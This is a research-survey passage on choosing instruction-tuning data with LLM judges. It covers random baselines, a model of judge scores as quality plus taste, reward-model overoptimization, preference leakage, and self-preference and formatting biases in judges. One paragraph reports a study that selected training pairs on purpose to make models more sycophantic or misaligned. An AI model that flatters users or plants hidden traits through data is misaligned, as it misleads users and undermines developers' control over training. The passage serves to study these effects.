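Random baselines are now common in selection papers, but some main comparisons still lack them. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares its method with random selection, the full pool and seven other selectors, using the same training settings throughout and 10,000 pairs for every subset. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) also includes a random baseline. Its method worked best with 50% of one pool and 80% of another, so keeping the same small percentage of the data may not suit every dataset.

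Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, kept training settings the same and compared every model with one trained on the full pool. Models trained on random subsets usually did worse than the full-pool model, with winning scores often between 0.9 and 1, while models trained on data chosen by their method usually scored above 1. Using less data therefore doesn't explain the gain here. Their human study is less convincing because it had no random baseline and chance could easily explain its results. People preferred the selected-data model to the full-pool model on 44 prompts to 37 for one pool, and 49 to 43 for the other.

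Han and Huang compared against random selection only in their medical test. Their main experiments compare 10% subsets with the full pool, but they do include DEITA and SelectIT on newer base models. The table shows winning scores against the full-pool model, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Pool and base model | DEITA: winning score | SelectIT: winning score | Full pool: AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | DEITA: AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | SelectIT: AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
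|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca with GPT-4 responses, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 1.15 | 13.2 | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| WizardLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.11 | 1.18 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| WizardLM, Mistral-7B | 1.14 | 1.28 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 11.2 |

Both methods beat the full pool in every direct comparison, but on AlpacaEval 2.0 they led in three cases and trailed in three. The largest differences, on WizardLM with Llama, favored the full pool by more than 3 points. Differences in prompts, judges and length correction could all contribute to the disagreement. Beating the full pool in direct comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee a higher leaderboard score, and these comparisons don't include a random baseline.

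Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five measures of difficulty against repeated random runs and found that random selection was often the best method. They attribute this to coverage, meaning how closely the mix of examples in a subset matches that of the full pool. Models trained on subsets further from the pool's mix tended to be less accurate, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. But these correlations include subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets usually match the pool better and also train better models, so size could account for part of the relationship.

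They then grouped examples into clusters and took one from each. On three question-answering datasets, this did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, it did better on some tests, such as MMLU, where training on 5% of the data scored 62.6, compared with 61.2 for random selection. On HumanEval, it did worse than random selection at 5% (31.8 compared with 36.5) but better at larger sizes. None of the five difficulty measures came from an LLM judge, but a judge that removes most of the code or creative writing from a pool would also reduce coverage.

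The 2026 direct tests of prompted judges, such as the UltraFeedback experiment, are more favorable to selection. But in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, which trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, DeepSeek-V3's lead over random selection varied because random data sometimes did well at intermediate dataset sizes. The model trained on filtered data improved, got worse and then improved again as the dataset grew, so a comparison at a single size could have given a misleading estimate of the judge's value.

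## When the selection judge and the evaluation judge share preferences

A random baseline can't show whether the selected data made a model more useful or only taught it a style that LLM judges like. Researchers have measured judges' preferences many times, but mostly in experiments where the judge, or a related model, wrote the text instead of selecting it.

### A score as quality plus taste

Suppose the selection judge's score for a training pair is a sum:

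score = Q + T

Q is the quality of the pair, or how much a careful reader would value the response. T is the judge's taste, which covers everything else that moves the score, such as bullet points or a certain tone. If Q and T are independent and normally distributed across the pool, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

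A filter now keeps the top 10% of pairs. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected pairs have an average score of 1.755 × 1.41, or 2.48. Q and T have equal variances, so they contribute equally:

gain in quality = gain in taste = 2.48 / 2 = 1.24

If the same judge evaluates the selected pairs, it reports a gain of 2.48, which is twice the real gain. A different evaluation judge has its own taste, also with a variance of 1. If the correlation between the two judges' tastes is ρ, the second judge reports:

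measured gain = 1.24 × (1 + ρ)

That is 1.24 when the tastes are unrelated, 1.86 when ρ is 0.5, and 2.48 when the tastes are identical. Random pairs average zero on both quality and taste, so subtracting a random baseline doesn't remove the exaggeration.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real judge. Taste could vary much less or much more than quality. The two also overlap in practice, because a detailed answer can be more useful to readers and also fit a judge's preferences better.

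Training can also change the proportions of quality and taste in the gain, because the figures describe the selected pairs, while a benchmark scores new answers by the trained model. If the model picks up a fraction a of the quality gain and a fraction b of the taste gain, the evaluation judge's scores rise by 1.24 × (a + ρb). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the real gain is 0.37, but the selection judge's scores (ρ = 1) would rise by 1.36, almost four times as much. Such an imbalance is plausible because a few thousand examples can probably teach a layout more easily than knowledge or reasoning.

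### Goodhart's law and the strength of the pressure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The sum of quality and taste is the mildest case. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss it under the name "regressional Goodhart". For independent, normally distributed quality and noise, both with a mean of 0, they show that:

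expected quality = score × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(T))

With equal variances, quality makes up half of any score. A stricter filter still raises quality, though by less than it raises scores. Quality falls only if higher scores no longer go with higher quality among the top-scoring answers. For example, a judge may have learned to prefer longer answers from examples where they were better, and then also prefer answers that are far too long.

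A filter's selection pressure can be expressed as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A random draw from a pool of N pairs picks each pair with probability 1/N. If the filter keeps a fraction r of the pool, a random draw from what remains picks each kept pair with probability 1/(rN), so the divergence is ln(1/r) nats. As an illustration, the table applies this formula to several retention rates, including those of AlpaGasus and DS2.

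| Share of pool kept | Shift (nats) | Gain in quality | Gain reported by the same judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 18% (AlpaGasus) | 1.73 | 1.04 | 2.07 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.24 | 2.48 |
| 3.3% (DS2) | 3.40 | 1.57 | 3.15 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 1.88 | 3.77 |

Gao and colleagues measured what happens under much greater pressure. Their models are obsolete, but the set-up is still common. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and a small reward model picked the best one. This shifts the distribution of answers by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. If d is the square root of that shift, the gold reward followed the curve:

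R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The gold reward rises until d = α / (2β) and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards.

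Keeping 10% of a pool is equivalent to picking the best of about 26 answers, so ordinary filters apply fairly mild pressure on this scale. If the curve peaked at 6 nats, for instance, a 10% filter would reach 85% of the maximum gain, and stricter filtering would still increase it. This suggests that judge-based filters exaggerate gains more often than they do harm. The comparison is loose, though, because Gao and colleagues measured the shift in a model's answers, while −ln r measures the shift in its training data. Repeated training on a small dataset may move the answers by a different amount.

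*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar limit in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The win rate again rose and then fell, even with a correction for length. The study used GPT-4's verdicts as its measure of true quality, so it would have missed any preference that GPT-4 shared with the training data.

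Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the true gain for normally distributed rewards:

true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the shift in nats, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. At 2.3 nats, the part of the limit that depends on K is 2.15σ. A perfect judge that kept the top tenth of a pool would gain 1.755σ, and the judge in the illustration gains 1.24σ.

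Because of the part that depends on M, extra pressure stops helping once it has used up the information in the reward model. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 8,192 answers per prompt and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of M. By analogy, a developer who makes a filter stricter without improving the judge should expect diminishing returns.

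### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a judge's preferences can pass through training data. The term refers to the inflated score that a judge gives to a model trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, producing three datasets. They trained two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each dataset, for a total of six trained models. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained models by comparing their answers to prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

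Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the model trained on author i's data, when its opponent is the model trained on author j's data. The preference leakage score compares each model's win rate under its own author with its average under both authors:

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

leakage = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

For example, on AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's data won 55.1% of comparisons against the Mistral model trained on Gemini's data when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini was. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. The Gemini-trained model won 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When two models are about evenly matched, the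 score is close to the gap between the judges' win rates, which is 18.3 points here.

| Trained model | Authors and judges | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0 | 2.3 |
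| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4 | 18.4 |

Every large leakage score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, yet the leakage between them was close to zero. Either both have weak preferences or their preferences are similar, and the formula can't distinguish these cases because it includes no independent measure of quality. Three people also compared answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their majority votes, Gemini was the most biased toward its own trained models and Llama the least.

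When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify answers by models trained on data the judges had generated, they did about as well as chance, so they didn't need to recognize these models to favor them. But a small text classifier could tell which model had generated the training data 82.4% of the time, so the training had left a consistent style. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

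### From writing the data to selecting it

The main experiment varied who wrote the training data, not who selected it. An author controls every word of a response, whereas a filter can only choose among existing responses. The large scores, from 13% to 37%, are therefore poor estimates of the effect of selection alone.

If a single model wrote the whole pool, a judge's preference for that model's style would barely affect a comparison with random data. For instance, text-davinci-003 wrote almost all of the Alpaca pool, so AlpaGasus and its random baseline were both trained mostly on its outputs. OpenAI's judges may have favored that style, but they would have favored it in both models. Judge bias could inflate AlpaGasus's gain only through differences between the selected and random pairs.

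A pool of responses from many models is riskier. If the selection judge prefers responses from its own model family, the filter will fill the dataset with them, and the setup starts to resemble the preference leakage experiment. Li and colleagues mixed different amounts of one model's data with other data and found that leakage rose with that model's share, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

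One of their additional tests is closer to data selection. They trained Mistral on human-written data, took two responses to each UltraFeedback instruction and had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better one. They then trained on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Average leakage was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the judges had written the responses. On AlpacaEval it was 2.7%. If the models were evenly matched, that is a gap of about 2.7 points on 805 prompts, with a standard error of up to 2.5, so it could be chance. The 7.7% on Arena-Hard is more than two standard errors, so it is less likely to be chance. The judges' smaller role may not be the only reason leakage was lower, because DPO also differs from ordinary instruction tuning.

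Data selection can pass a preference on to the trained model when someone designs it to. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected from existing preference pairs, without writing new responses. It prompted a teacher model to show a behavior such as flattering the user, then scored each pair by how much the prompt increased the teacher's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. Other models trained on the selected subsets became more sycophantic, or more misaligned, than models trained on random subsets. Ordinary quality filters don't search for a hidden trait this way, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but not how large it usually is.

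### How strongly judges favor their own family

Measuring self-preference is difficult because a strong model may prefer its own answers for good reason. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers, and pairs within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale counted as equal in quality. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders:

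self-preference = share of pairs where it chose its own answer both times − the same share for a designated answer by another model

The results ran from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. LongCat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for the designated answers by other models. Seventeen of the 20 results were statistically significant, but only eight of those were positive, so a judge can't be assumed to favor itself. The results also depend on using GPT-5 and Gemini as the standard of quality. If those two overrated a model's style, they would rate its answers as equal to better ones, and the model would seem biased against itself even if it judged its own work accurately.

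*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings as the standard instead. Trained raters scored 5,364 answers by nine models, and the same models scored them too. A regression then estimated how much higher a judge scored its own answers, and those of models in its family, than the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude judges also favored their own families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gap between two strong models was often no larger.

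*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used one model from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) to judge answers by another model from each family. The 194 prompts, six pairs of families, two answer orders and four judges produced 9,312 verdicts. Although no judge saw its own answers, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. The effect ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

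Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token when the answer came from its own model family as when it came from another. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity is the cause. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers left the effect almost unchanged, which suggests that answer quality doesn't explain it.

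Other researchers think most reported self-preference is an artifact. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an analysis by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about hard questions. A judge that can't distinguish the better answer still has to pick one, and a simple count may treat some of those guesses as bias. The paper also cites evidence that stronger models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better.

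### Preferences that judges from different companies share

Changing the evaluation judge reduces the problem only if the new judge has different preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists and the other in plain prose. The formatting score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. The length score is the share for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The longer answer is a padded version of the shorter one, so an unbiased judge should call a tie.

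| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta clearly preferred markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose it 57% of the time, while the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A filter run by Gemini could therefore select heavily formatted responses, and Claude would then score the resulting model higher for its formatting. Gemini and Claude had opposite preferences for length, so the correlation ρ between two judges depends on which features vary in the pool.

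Two other papers also give mixed evidence on whether judges share preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of the four judges it tested preferred longer answers, but found no such preference in the fourth, Skywork. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how verbose an answer was correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The paper also identifies a bias that its judges share, which averaging their verdicts can't remove.

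### Training on highly rated but biased answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested what happens when flawed answers get past a judge. They had GPT-4o rewrite 50 good answers to add a known source of bias, such as needless length, an appeal to authority or a factual error. The rewriting continued until GPT-4o scored the answers at least 9 out of 10. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either the highest-scoring biased answer to each question or the clean answers, and tested it on 92 other questions. The judges were GPT-4o and JudgeLM, a small open model trained for judging.

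| Training data | Score from GPT-4o | Score from JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,000 Alpaca pairs and 50 clean answers | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 Alpaca pairs and 50 biased answers | 8.79 | 7.99 |

GPT-4o had approved the biased answers, yet it gave the model trained on them a lower score than the model trained on clean ones. Using the same judge for selection and evaluation therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score. JudgeLM slightly preferred the model trained on biased answers, and also did so with 10 and 30 training examples. This fits the idea that evaluation judges can score the same flaw differently.

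The differences are small for a set of 92 questions, and adding the 1,000 Alpaca pairs removed the gap under GPT-4o. On harder exam questions, JudgeLM also preferred the model trained on clean answers. The approval scores may also have been unreliable, because in a separate test GPT-4o gave answers with some of the added biases an average of only about 4. The experiment is good evidence that a highly rated answer can have a flaw that matters in training, but weak evidence about how often a normal filter selects such answers.

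### Evidence that the gains are not only taste

Two results suggest that selection does more than fit a model to its judge's preferences. Human raters preferred AlpaGasus to the model trained on the full pool, and in the UltraFeedback experiment of 2026, data selected by DeepSeek beat random data by similar margins under judges from other developers.

In the illustration's formula, the gain is proportional to a + b when measured by the selection judge and to a + ρb when measured by another judge. If the two gains are about equal, either the model learned little of the selection judge's taste (b is small) or the judges' tastes are nearly the same (ρ is close to 1). The result from several judges therefore makes a preference peculiar to DeepSeek an unlikely explanation, but a preference that most LLM judges share could still explain it. Soumik's results make formatting the obvious candidate,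 but adjusting for formatting and length changed the UltraFeedback gains very little. Any shared taste would have to involve something less visible, such as tone or the habit of covering every side of a question.

Human ratings are better evidence of whether the gains are real, because people don't share all of the judges' preferences. But the AlpaGasus raters never saw responses from the model trained on random data, and the result of the human comparison between DEITA and random data could easily be due to chance. On tests with answer keys, models trained on judge-selected data have often scored a point or two higher than models trained on random data. The judges' shared preferences alone can't easily explain that difference, so it's reasonable to conclude that part of the gain is real. No human study so far has been large enough to measure how much of a typical AlpacaEval gain is real.

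### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would have each of several judges select a subset of the same size from the same pool, then have every judge score the models trained on each subset. The published experiments cover parts of this design. AlpaGasus used two selection judges but mostly one evaluation judge, while the UltraFeedback experiment trained on one judge's selections and used four evaluation judges.

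Suppose judges A and B produced these gains over a random baseline, in percentage points:

| Data selected by | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 9 |

The average gain is 10.5 points when the same judge selects the data and evaluates the model, and 7.5 points when different judges do. The 3-point difference estimates how much preferences specific to one judge inflate the score. Each judge appears once in each role in both averages, so the difference isn't affected if A selects better data or gives higher scores overall.

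One judge's scores alone would be misleading. A scores the model trained on its own selections 5 points above the other model, but part of that gap exists because A's selections were better, as B's scores also suggest. Awuni and colleagues found the same problem in their data. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen seemed strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4), because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When they compared different judges' support for the same family, the estimated bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi.

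The pool should have a single author, or each selection should contain the same mix of authors, so that the experiment measures selection rather than preference leakage. Reporting how much the selections overlap would also help, because if two judges choose nearly the same pairs, we can learn little about their preferences from similar scores.

Crossing the judges can't detect a preference that all of them share, because that preference would raise all four numbers in the table. Detecting it requires human ratings and tasks that a program can check. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts for a model trained on selected data, compared with one trained on random data.

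| Main cause of the gain | Selection judge's verdict | Other LLM judges | Human raters | Checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better content | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher, if the tasks use it |
| One judge's private taste | Higher | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| A taste common to LLM judges | Higher | Higher | Little change | Little change |
| A style that people like too | Higher | Higher | Higher | Little change |

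The human raters should compare the selected-data models with the random baseline on the same prompts as the LLM judges, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Their votes will tend to show a smaller margin than the LLM judges' votes even if no judge is biased, because inconsistent votes pull a win rate toward 50%. Awuni and colleagues used labels from two annotators who agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons. Several people would therefore need to rate each comparison so that the analysis could correct for their inconsistency.

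Estimating private taste would need many prompts but fewer repeated training runs. If one model turns out unusually well by luck, both judges should score it higher, so most of that luck cancels in the subtraction. Sampling error doesn't cancel in the same way. With 805 prompts and win rates near 50%, the 3-point difference in the example would have a standard error of up to 1.8 points. About 2,500 prompts would reduce that to 1 point.
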